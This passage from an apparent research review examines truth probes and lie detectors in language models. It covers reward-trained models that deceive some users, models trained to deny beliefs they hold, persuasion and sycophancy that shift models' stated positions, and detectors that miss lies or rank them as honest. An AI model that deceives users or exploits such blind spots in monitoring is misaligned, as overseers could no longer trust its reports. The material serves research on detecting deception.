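At the final layer, the directions of the better probe and the ally-trained probe were 54 to 58 degrees apart in the four rewarded models that Jayabahu compared. They would be 180 degrees apart if the better probe were just the ally-trained one with its sign reversed. The better probe also could not work by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and role can follow that rule. Jayabahu did not keep the scores on held-out ally trials, so the evidence that one probe works for both roles is indirect.

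The probe trained on both roles could still decode the true bit. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because training on both roles also gave the probe about twice as many examples (700 instead of roughly 350), including labelled rival trials.

The reversal also depended on the layer. In one of the rewarded Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe read the truth perfectly at earlier layers, then dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The paper noted that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could be reading either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. Such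 probes usually kept giving the correct answer on Bob's prompts in the middle layers, but their behaviour was harder to predict in later layers.

A reversed probe might follow either the answer that the task prescribes or the one that the model is about to give. These are identical when the model plays perfectly, and Jayabahu did not compare them on trials where the model makes mistakes. Results from the last two models in the table hint that the upcoming answer matters. Each model gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so about half of its answers were false by chance. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the ally-trained probes did not reverse. This would make sense if the probes read a mixture of the truth and the upcoming answer, because only the truth varies when the answer is constant.

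Another Mistral model also fits this explanation. It answered every rival falsely, but its ally-trained probe scored 0.970. It had answered only 53% of allies correctly, so a probe that read its upcoming answers would have failed in training. The instructed Gemma model fits less well. About a fifth of its answers to rivals were true, so a probe that copied those answers would have scored about 0.2, well above the observed 0.015. Perhaps the probe tracked how strongly the model favoured each answer, which can reverse more completely than the answers themselves. If so, the ally-trained probes are partly reading the answer the model favours in the current conversation, the possibility that Yu and colleagues' experiments did not rule out.

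Other properties can coincide with truth in a probe's training data. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct when asked afterwards, by collecting right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Directions learned from correctness labels alone ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight transfer tests between mathematics and film trivia. Like Yu and colleagues' finding, this is more of a problem for detecting errors than for measuring belief.

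A probe can also confuse truth with what the prompt leads a reader to expect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this by telling a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements fit the prompt and true ones violate it. Probes trained on a single type of truth did poorly on these examples and on sycophantic lies.

### Training a new probe for every prompt

Researchers often want to know whether changing the prompt alters a model's representation of truth. If they train a new probe under each prompt, a difference in the readings could come from the model or from the probe.

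Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the order to deceive rivals, ranging from a hint to a strict demand, and gave them to the same Llama-3.1-8B model. With a new ally-trained probe for each version, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Jayabahu also trained one probe under a reference wording and used it unchanged on the other 14, where it scored between 0.875 and 1.000 and never reversed. The low scores from the refitted probes therefore do not show that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, then scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

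This is possible because many directions can separate the ally trials. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, and there are only about 350 ally trials to train on, so small differences between prompts could change which direction the probe learns. The model's behaviour did not explain the spread in AUROC. Under two wordings, the model deceived rivals almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of the time), but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

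Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar sensitivity in deception probes, which they trained to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma-2-9B, the choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. On questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knew the facts, a standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same responses from the same model, so the difference must come from the probe.

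A frozen probe is not always the better choice, because the representations can also change. In Jayabahu's experiment, activations from layer 16 onward differed more between wordings on rival trials than on ally trials. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how the direction separating true from false completions changes when a prompt includes background text. The directions with and without the text were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never fully matched. The text usually increased the separation between true and false. These directions come from comparing prompts that tell the model to support a statement with prompts that tell it to refute the statement, so they may also mix truth with the assigned side.

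A frozen probe can miss information that has moved to a different direction. When Jayabahu took a probe trained on both roles in the original game and applied it to a version where the model had to work out the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. A new probe trained on that version reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting results from both the frozen and the newly trained probe before attributing a difference to the model.

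### A secret written in the prompt

In the original game, the prompt states the bit, and the probe trained on both roles can read it by layer 4 in the rewarded Gemma model. The probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. If so, the perfect scores would be much less relevant to facts the model has to recall from its training, such as whether sound crosses a vacuum.

The version where the model works out the bit addresses part of this concern. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. The rule and the order of the quantities vary, so the model needs both to find the answer. In an instructed Gemma model, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. Separate probes read the rule and the position of the larger number perfectly at layer 8, which suggests that the model needed further processing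 to combine them.

But this model deceived rivals on only about half the trials and answered allies correctly about three-quarters of the time. Jayabahu tried and failed three times to use reward training to make a model deceive only rivals in this version. The evidence for a near-total reversal in a reward-trained model, with the truth still perfectly readable, therefore comes from a setup where the prompt states the secret.

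Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide better evidence that a truth the model has worked out can survive reward training. They gave a small Qwen model logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The model received some reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. When the reward for honest answers was too small by comparison, the model came to call nearly everything derivable. A probe trained before the reward training could still detect the truth afterwards. By then the model's answers barely varied, so a probe that detected only the answers would have revealed almost nothing about the truth.

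Even when a probe can read the truth from a model's activations, the model may not use that information to answer. When Jayabahu pushed the rewarded Gemma model's activations along the better probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became true. The ally-trained direction measured truth less well but generally influenced the answers more. Working in Long and colleagues' setting, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Decodability is Not Causality* only about 12% overlap between the features a truth probe weighted most and those the output was most sensitive to.

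### From a single letter to a page of argument

Jayabahu did not test the game's lessons on long answers, but the confusion over labels could easily arise there. When a model writes an honest explanation, its claims are both true and what the task calls for, so a probe trained on such text could learn either property. When the model argues that sound travels through empty space, its central claim is false but still what the task calls for. A probe that had learned to detect what the task calls for might score that claim as true, even if the model continued to represent it as false.

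The two AUROCs need not sum to one on a persuasive page, because the page mixes false claims with true ones. For example, space agencies do publish planetary "sounds", and the task calls for mentioning them as well as asserting the false conclusion. A probe that tracked what the task calls for would score nearly every claim on the page as true, so its AUROC for truth within the page would move towards 0.5 rather than 0. A truth signal that seems to fade during an argument may therefore be as misleading as one that seems to reverse.

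Training a probe on both honest and false text should be easier in persuasion research than in ordinary monitoring. Someone monitoring a deployed model for unknown lies may have no labelled examples of it answering falsely, but a persuasion researcher can create them by choosing facts that the model can state correctly, having it argue for and against each one, and labelling every claim by its truth regardless of the side. The training data would then include true and false claims that the model defends, as well as true and false claims that it attacks. If a probe without this training scores the third paragraph's claim about sound as true, that is little evidence that the model has come to represent the claim as true.

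## How the representation changes while a model argues one side

In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on both true and false answers could still detect the truth when the model answered falsely. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on a similar mixture, but its readings reversed during some conversations. In one of them, the model argued both sides of a question, and the probe's readings changed with the side it was arguing. That conversation is the most direct evidence so far on whether a model keeps representing a claim as false while arguing for it.

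### Taking a reading in the middle of a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes-or-no questions and balanced them so that "yes" was the true answer to about half. Some were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

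To take a reading at some point in a conversation, they added a question as the next user message and filled in the model's answer themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the activations at the answer token each time, which gave them readings for both the true and the false answer, whichever one Gemma would have chosen.

They summarized the readings with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

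For each question q, a⁺ is the true answer, a⁻ is the false one, and φ is the probe's score before the logistic function turns it into a probability. Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, and the true and false answers to a second question score 1 and −1. The margin is 5 + 2 = 7. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, while the scores for the second question stay the same, the margin becomes −3 + 2 = −1.

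A negative margin therefore means that the false answers score higher on balance, though not necessarily on every question. Anything that raises or lowers all the scores equally doesn't affect the margin, which was useful because one of the conversations pushed both true and false answers towards "false".

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on generic questions with no preceding conversation. They then tested it after a short script in which the user announces that today is opposite day. The model's scripted reply plays along by saying that today is not opposite day, so it will not give opposite answers. Two questions with false answers follow, including one where the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun.

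The margin on new science questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labelled the answers by whether they were actually true, and used the improved probe for their main experiments.

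### Consciousness and chakras

The improved probe still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a user questions a model about its own consciousness. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and ends by describing itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations from scripts, presenting the model's side as Gemma's own although Gemma had not written it.

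The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for generic questions, but became negative in both cases for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers also changed, as the table shows.

| Questions Gemma answered correctly | No prior conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Its own identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
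| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", are a partial exception to the finding that generic knowledge survives. Lampinen and colleagues class them as generic, but Gemma got many more of them wrong after a conversation in which it called itself a god.

The choice of layer could have exaggerated the stability of the generic facts. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in these same conversations, which favours layers where such facts stay readable. But the pattern was similar across the later layers, starting about a third of the way through the model, where factuality first becomes reliably readable. They also tried a method that finds a direction without labels, but it was less robust, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance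 even on generic facts.

Next, Gemma wrote its own replies in a live version of the consciousness conversation, with the user's side changed as little as possible. The topic-relevant readings reversed again, so the effect does not depend on giving Gemma replies it would not have written itself. The comparison can't show much more than this, because a model computes the same activations for a given text whether it or someone else wrote it.

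Stories had a much weaker effect. In these tests, the user asks for a story, the model writes one, and the questions follow. A story about a civilization living inside the sun barely changed the readings. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model under test, changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. So reading false or fanciful content is not enough to produce a full reversal. But the stories also differed from the conversations in length, number of turns and subject, so the fictional framing may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

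A persuasive page about sound in space falls between these cases. Like a story, it is a single reply to an explicit request, but it makes assertions in the model's own voice, as the conversations do. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this kind of text.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at following a long conversation. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day as Gemma did, but it could not be used to test the longer conversations. It got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right even with no conversation before them, so there was no stable reading to reverse.

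### Arguing both sides

In the experiment closest to persuasion, Lampinen and colleagues had another language model write an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. They replayed this script to Gemma and took readings as it played each part in turn. After a few turns, the reading for questions about consciousness shifted back and forth with the part Gemma was playing.

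This is hard to explain as the gradual effect of good arguments. By the middle of the debate, both sides have made their case, and each new message adds little to the transcript, but the speaker changes every time. If Gemma's reading depended on the arguments so far, it should drift or settle rather than jump back at every change of speaker.

A similar thing happened at the end of the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the user says the model has been undergoing an evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its responses. The model's scripted reply criticizes what it said earlier. The margin for questions about chakras moved substantially back towards the true answers but did not become positive. One message in a different role can therefore undo much of the change, although this does not show that Gemma would have retracted its claims when asked,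 because the researchers supplied the self-criticism.

The same exchange reduced the margin on generic facts, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues speculate that playing a model that criticizes itself makes Gemma less confident in its other answers.

### A changed belief or a played role

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the representation changes to fit the part the model is currently playing while the model's knowledge stays the same. The representation's rapid swings are the best evidence for this. People in a debate club do not normally change their minds each time they switch sides, and it would be odd to attribute a new belief to Gemma with every message.

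*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that this kind of conversation moves models away from their usual role. The researchers recorded the average activations of three models as they played hundreds of characters, then found the direction that separates these characters from the default assistant. Coding requests kept the models close to the assistant end. Conversations that pressed them to reflect on their own workings, or that involved emotionally vulnerable users, moved them away from it. A long discussion of a model's consciousness clearly involves that kind of reflection. However, these results support only half of the explanation, because moving away from the assistant role is different from changing what the model represents as true.

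A changed belief should also have consequences beyond one reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such consequences in models playing historical figures such as Darwin. They inserted a false claim from the character's era as the model's own statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. A model that believed the claim should defend it in the first test and reason from it in the second.

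Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers per figure, defended the figure's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the figure would have accepted. It reasoned consistently from the false beliefs 34.5% of the time. It often retracted the claim while staying in character. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the fine-tuning raised the truth reading for these false beliefs by only 0.05. Personas set up by a prompt or by examples in the conversation also had little effect on the reading. More thorough character training raised the rate of defence to about 62% and the reading by 0.124, so the tests can detect deeper changes.

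This supports the idea that models can play a character without believing what the character says. It also makes Lampinen and colleagues' result more puzzling, because it is unclear why playing a spiritual guide should reverse the truth reading when playing Darwin hardly moves it. One difference is that in the chakras script the model itself makes increasingly extreme claims over many turns, while the prompts for historical figures mostly describe a character.

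### What the improved probe might still be reading

The role-play explanation assumes that the probe measures truth, or at least what the model treats as true in its current role. A simpler possibility is that the probe detects the answer the role prescribes rather than truth, and that the model's representation of truth never changes.

The simplest form of this confusion cannot explain the reversals, because a probe that detected only the prescribed answer would have failed on the opposite-day examples in its own training data. But those examples separate truth from the prescribed answer for just one short script and one set of generic facts. A probe can classify them correctly and still fail elsewhere, as one of Jayabahu's did on a new version of the game.

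Opposite day also doesn't rule out that the probe detects what the current speaker believes rather than what is true. Someone playing the game says false things but still knows the truth, while the character in the chakras conversation apparently believes what it says. A probe for the speaker's beliefs would therefore be right on ordinary questions and on opposite day but reversed in the chakras conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues found. Their training data can't be used to distinguish the speaker's beliefs from truth.

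An experiment on the same Gemma model is evidence against this reading, at least for short prompts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on simple true and false statements and on questions that came with an instruction to answer falsely. For instance, the model is told to answer "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, but "Yes" is still labeled true. These questions serve the same purpose as the opposite-day examples.

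The next test used an invented character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13 but is free to give any answer. If the probe detected the speaker's belief, it should have scored 13 above 42. Instead it ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Gemma was also told to be a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters with false beliefs. With true and false answers both placed under the character's prompt, the probe still had an average AUROC of 0.900. Its worst result, for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter, was 0.693, still well above 0.5, the level below which it would have tended to rank false answers above true ones.

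Playing a role with false beliefs therefore does not always reverse a truth probe, even in Gemma 3 27B. But von Klinski and colleagues used only a short character description and a single question, and they note that they did not study longer conversations. They also read the activations after a complete answer instead of at a "Yes" or "No". Either difference might account for the conflicting results. An obvious next step would be to run their probe on the chakras conversation. If it still separated true from false answers, the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found would look like a fault of their own probe.

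Another possibility is that the truth remains readable but along a different direction. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe to questions asked alone or on opposite day, then used it unchanged in the conversations. The probe kept working on generic facts, so any change of direction would have to affect mainly the topic under discussion. Their steering test gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Pushing activations along a related direction favoured "yes" in a fresh conversation but "no" after the conversation about chakras. The same push still favoured "yes" after the conversation about consciousness, so the reversal is not a general result of long conversations.

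The deflationary explanation and the role-play explanation are both still possible, and they have different implications for the page about sound. If the probe is at fault, Gemma may represent the false claim as false throughout. If the representation itself changes with the role, Gemma may not represent the claim as false while it plays the advocate, so the claim would not contradict its internal representation. Whether a model can lie in a role it is playing is a separate question.

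### How far the debate resembles ordinary persuasion

"Do you experience qualia?" is a poor test question for truth because it has no agreed answer. A negative margin on such questions shows that the reading has moved away from Gemma's default answer, which may not be true. The chakras conversation avoids most of this problem, but it is not a debate. The debate in which the reading swings is the most relevant result, but it comes from a single script about consciousness. A debate over a settled fact, such as whether sound crosses a vacuum, would be a better test. Gemma's reading for that kind of fact stayed correct through both long conversations, but neither conversation disputed it.

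The researchers also took their readings from questions they asked after each part of the conversation, not from the sentences of the argument. For the page about sound, this would mean stopping the model after the third paragraph and asking it whether sound can cross a vacuum. The reply might reveal what the model represented while writing that paragraph. But Lampinen and colleagues concede that asking a question may itself change the model's role, for example from advocate to quiz taker. They also measured the activations after supplying an answer, so they could not test whether these representations influenced what Gemma wrote.

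### What models say and do after a debate

Changes in a model's answers are easier to measure than changes in its activations, and researchers have measured them in much larger models. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on an issue, had them debate it or read about it, then asked again. They also checked whether the models' actions changed, using tasks in which each choice of tool implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant would count as support for veganism.

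In the debates, two models took opposite sides on moral dilemmas or on whether to answer risky requests. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. In a separate set-up, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another with relevant facts, and GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases. The table compares the debates with a task in which the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing before answering survey questions.

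| Model | Position after debate | Actions after debate | Position after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Because the models' actions also changed, it is less likely that they were only being polite about their opponents' arguments. But their actions did not closely match their stated positions over time. In longer persuasion sessions, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

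These debates do not isolate the effect of arguing for a side, because each model also read its opponent's case and may have changed its position in response. Most of the questions were about values, where changing one's mind is not an error. Geng and colleagues also chose questions on which models tend to disagree, and a model's answers to these may be easier to change than its answers about settled facts.

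One of their reading tests fits the role-play explanation well. They removed up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question, then asked the question again. Grok 4 changed its position 90.0% of the time after reading the full conservative texts, and between 83.3% and 90.0% of the time after reading them with sentences removed. The overall character of the text seems to have mattered more than the evidence it contained, though their method may have missed relevant sentences that used different vocabulary.

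Models also shift towards the user in ordinary disagreements. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge model classified every reply in 300 five-turn conversations with simulated users. In 44.0% of the conversations, the model did not take the user's position at first but did by the end.

Persuasion can also change models' answers to factual questions. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, sent six models a series of messages arguing for false answers. After each message they asked the original question separately, leaving that exchange out of the conversation so that it could not influence later turns. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini avoided being talked into a wrong answer 84.0% of the time, but Llama 3.2-3B did so only 4.3% of the time. Averaged over general, medical and social questions, the 7-billion-parameter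 version of Qwen 2.5 resisted more often (49.3%) than the 72-billion-parameter version (32.5%), so size did not reliably predict resistance. Asking the question separately makes it less likely that a model is just conceding a point to be agreeable. But the persuasive messages are still in the model's context when it answers, so it may still be playing the role of someone who has been convinced.

### Whether the shift lasts

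Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately after each debate or reading session and did not study how long they last. They define a shift as the difference between a model's answers with and without the accumulated text. The debate does not change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts from the original position unless something carries the text over, such as the memory features that some assistants now have. Within a single conversation, the shift could fade once the topic changes or persist until someone challenges it. The partial recovery after one corrective exchange about chakras suggests that a shift can be undone quickly, though that is a single scripted case.

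This complicates the usual way of finding out what a model believes. A model asked in a new conversation whether sound can cross a vacuum will probably say no, but it might say yes if asked right after it has written its argument. Hollinsworth and colleagues' smallest-change rule does not avoid the problem, because deleting only the instruction to persuade leaves the model's argument in place, and that argument may be enough to change the answer.

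## What lie detectors pick up in persuasion and role-play

A model's answer about a claim can change once it has argued for that claim, so researchers want a way to check what the model believes without asking it. Lie detectors are one attempt. They score a model's own response as honest or as a lie, meaning something the model states while believing it false, whereas truth probes score a statement as true or false regardless of who wrote it. To build a lie detector, developers need examples of lies, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie.

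Natarajan and colleagues describe the standard way to train a lie-detection probe. The researcher tells a model to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a deceptive person in another, then fills in the same reply to both, such as a statement that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. The researcher discards the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe trains on fragments such as "The blue whale is the", which are not yet true or false. Natarajan and colleagues say that such probes capture deceptive intent. The safer claim is that they capture the instruction, since only the instruction differs between the two halves of the training data.

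Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared this design with three others. The first applies a probe to the token where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" The second uses the pattern of the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after the response. In the third, another language model reads the transcript, including any written reasoning, and judges whether the first model lied. A high score from any of these could reflect the response being false, but it could also reflect the instruction behind it, the model's role or the response's wording.

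### Lies that nobody ordered

A prompt can ask a model to argue that sound crosses a vacuum without mentioning lying, so it matters whether detectors trained on lies told on instruction also work on other kinds. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt stated a fact and set up a scenario in which a user asks about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. For the incentive-only prompts, another language model labeled which responses were deceptive.

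A detector trained on unordered deception reached a balanced accuracy of 98.0% on ordered deception, and one trained on ordered deception reached 89.3% on the unordered kind. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared, so guessing gives 50%.) Detectors that also had to name the type of deception did much worse. After training on ordered examples, they correctly labelled only 16.4% of unordered fabrications and 39.3% of unordered omissions, compared with 99.5% of honest responses. The deception directions from the two settings were roughly 60 degrees apart, so they overlapped only partly.

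Detectors trained on unordered deception transfer better, possibly because an order to deceive is an easy cue for a detector to learn. Without an order, the detector must rely on another difference between the responses. That difference may not be belief, because the judging model saw only text and the detector may have learned whatever the judge responds to. When Luikham labelled 120 responses by hand, the judge agreed on 85% of the fabrication labels and 82% of the omission labels.

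Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie. They built 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One type believes that the user is female. It uses feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief it was denying. They did this because they had examined seven older families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a detector failed on those older models, it may have been because they weren't lying.

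Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting ordinary prompted lies in more capable models. On the model organisms, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the standard instruction probe, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe. The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the lie.

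Training the model to lie, rather than prompting it, explains only one of the three failures. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the instruction probe and the unrelated questions were still close to guessing, so these two methods could not handle this type of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its drop. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may be useful as one tool among several in an audit.

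How well a detector works also depends on the type of lie in its training data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained detectors on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations and tested them on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies that open models produced. No type was best in every test, and the ranking changed between an early and a later layer. Training on all three types together never gave the best result.

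One of those sets is close to persuasion. In the "convincing game", the model has to convince a user of something it believes to be false about itself, for example that it is human. Moustafa and colleagues' simplest detector reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the early layer of a Mistral model and 0.84 at the later one. Natarajan and colleagues' standard instruction probe reached 0.984 on Gemma-2-9B. But the same probe did worse than guessing on lies under pressure in the MASK benchmark. The convincing game includes an explicit instruction to mislead, so the probe's near-perfect score there may show that it detects such an instruction.

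Natarajan and colleagues also tried matching probes to types of deception. The best single probe raised the average AUROC over ten datasets by only 0.032, from 0.689. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, but they chose the probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit on the gain.

### Characters who hold false views

Von Klinski and colleagues also used their 15 characters with false beliefs to test other researchers' detectors. Three models answered factual questions both as the default assistant and in character. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character clearly got wrong, which left 8,916 responses. They tested eight earlier probes alongside their own, which they had trained on a mixture of simple facts and questions with an instruction to answer falsely.

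Most of the earlier probes appear to work well when each response stays with the prompt that produced it. In that setup, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can separate them just by detecting the prompt. The second test therefore put both answers under the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

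| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

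The last column shows that many of these probes may be detecting instruction-following rather than honesty. The model is told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer (13) is true but breaks this rule, while [11] is false but follows it. The earlier probes in the table scored [11] as more honest. Their training data usually came from models for which being honest and following instructions go together.

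Obedience cannot fully explain these results. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt did worst on the bracket test but still worked when both answers shared the character's prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounding properties remain unidentified.

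Researchers also disagree about what counts as success here. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, even if the character sincerely holds the view. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a reader gets the same falsehood either way. Cooney and colleagues require the model to believe the opposite in the context where it speaks, and they warn that a role-play prompt might make it sincerely adopt the false belief. Under their definition, flagging the flat-earther could be a false alarm. The score of 0.976 therefore shows that the assistant's view remains readable while the model plays the character, but whether the character is lying depends on which definition is used.

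Playing a role has some effect on truth readings. When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, their truth probe's scores fell less for false claims the figure would have accepted than for other false claims on the same topics. This held for all 15 figures. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so most of that score was there before the model took on any role. False claims that people once found convincing seem to start closer to "true" than plainly silly ones. Persuasive text is full of such claims, and a lie detector whose cut-off was chosen using silly claims could miss them.

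### The same denial, honest and dishonest

Wording can distort a detector's scores as badly as a role can. In another part of Liars' Bench, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. A denial counts as a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer. On these lies, five of Moustafa and colleagues' detectors had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 in the Mistral model, so they usually scored the lies as more honest than the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a direct fabrication.

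Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, offer a simpler possibility. In Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a denial,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of lies with the feature − share of honest answers with it).

Here the shares are 0.899 and 0.068, which gives 0.916. Searching for "I do not know" would therefore find most of these lies without looking inside the model. A detector that treated admissions of ignorance as a sign of honesty would score 1 − 0.916 = 0.084. Reversed scores as low as these can therefore arise even if the model's internal representations are not reversed.

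Al Zami and colleagues tested this with persona directions. They had Llama play deceptive characters and honest ones, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. This method doesn't require labelled lies. None of the characters in an existing set of 15 lies by pretending not to know the answer, so they added four who do, along with three who are honestly ignorant and three who know the answer and give it.

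The direction from the enlarged set had an average AUROC of 0.899 over five datasets, compared with 0.778 for an instruction probe at the same layer. But a direction made only from the ten new characters was detecting denials, whether or not they were honest. It flagged 88% of the lies about hazardous knowledge, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

To hold the wording fixed, Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. The researchers also scored 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of those scores ranged up to 0.733, so the persona directions did no better than the best random ones. Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest replies answer different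 questions, and activations also differ by topic.

A second kind of direction did better. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They wrote the same denials after every question and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The resulting direction should indicate whether the model knows the answer it is denying. The table compares the two kinds of direction on denials with matching wording.

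| Model | Top of the random range | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
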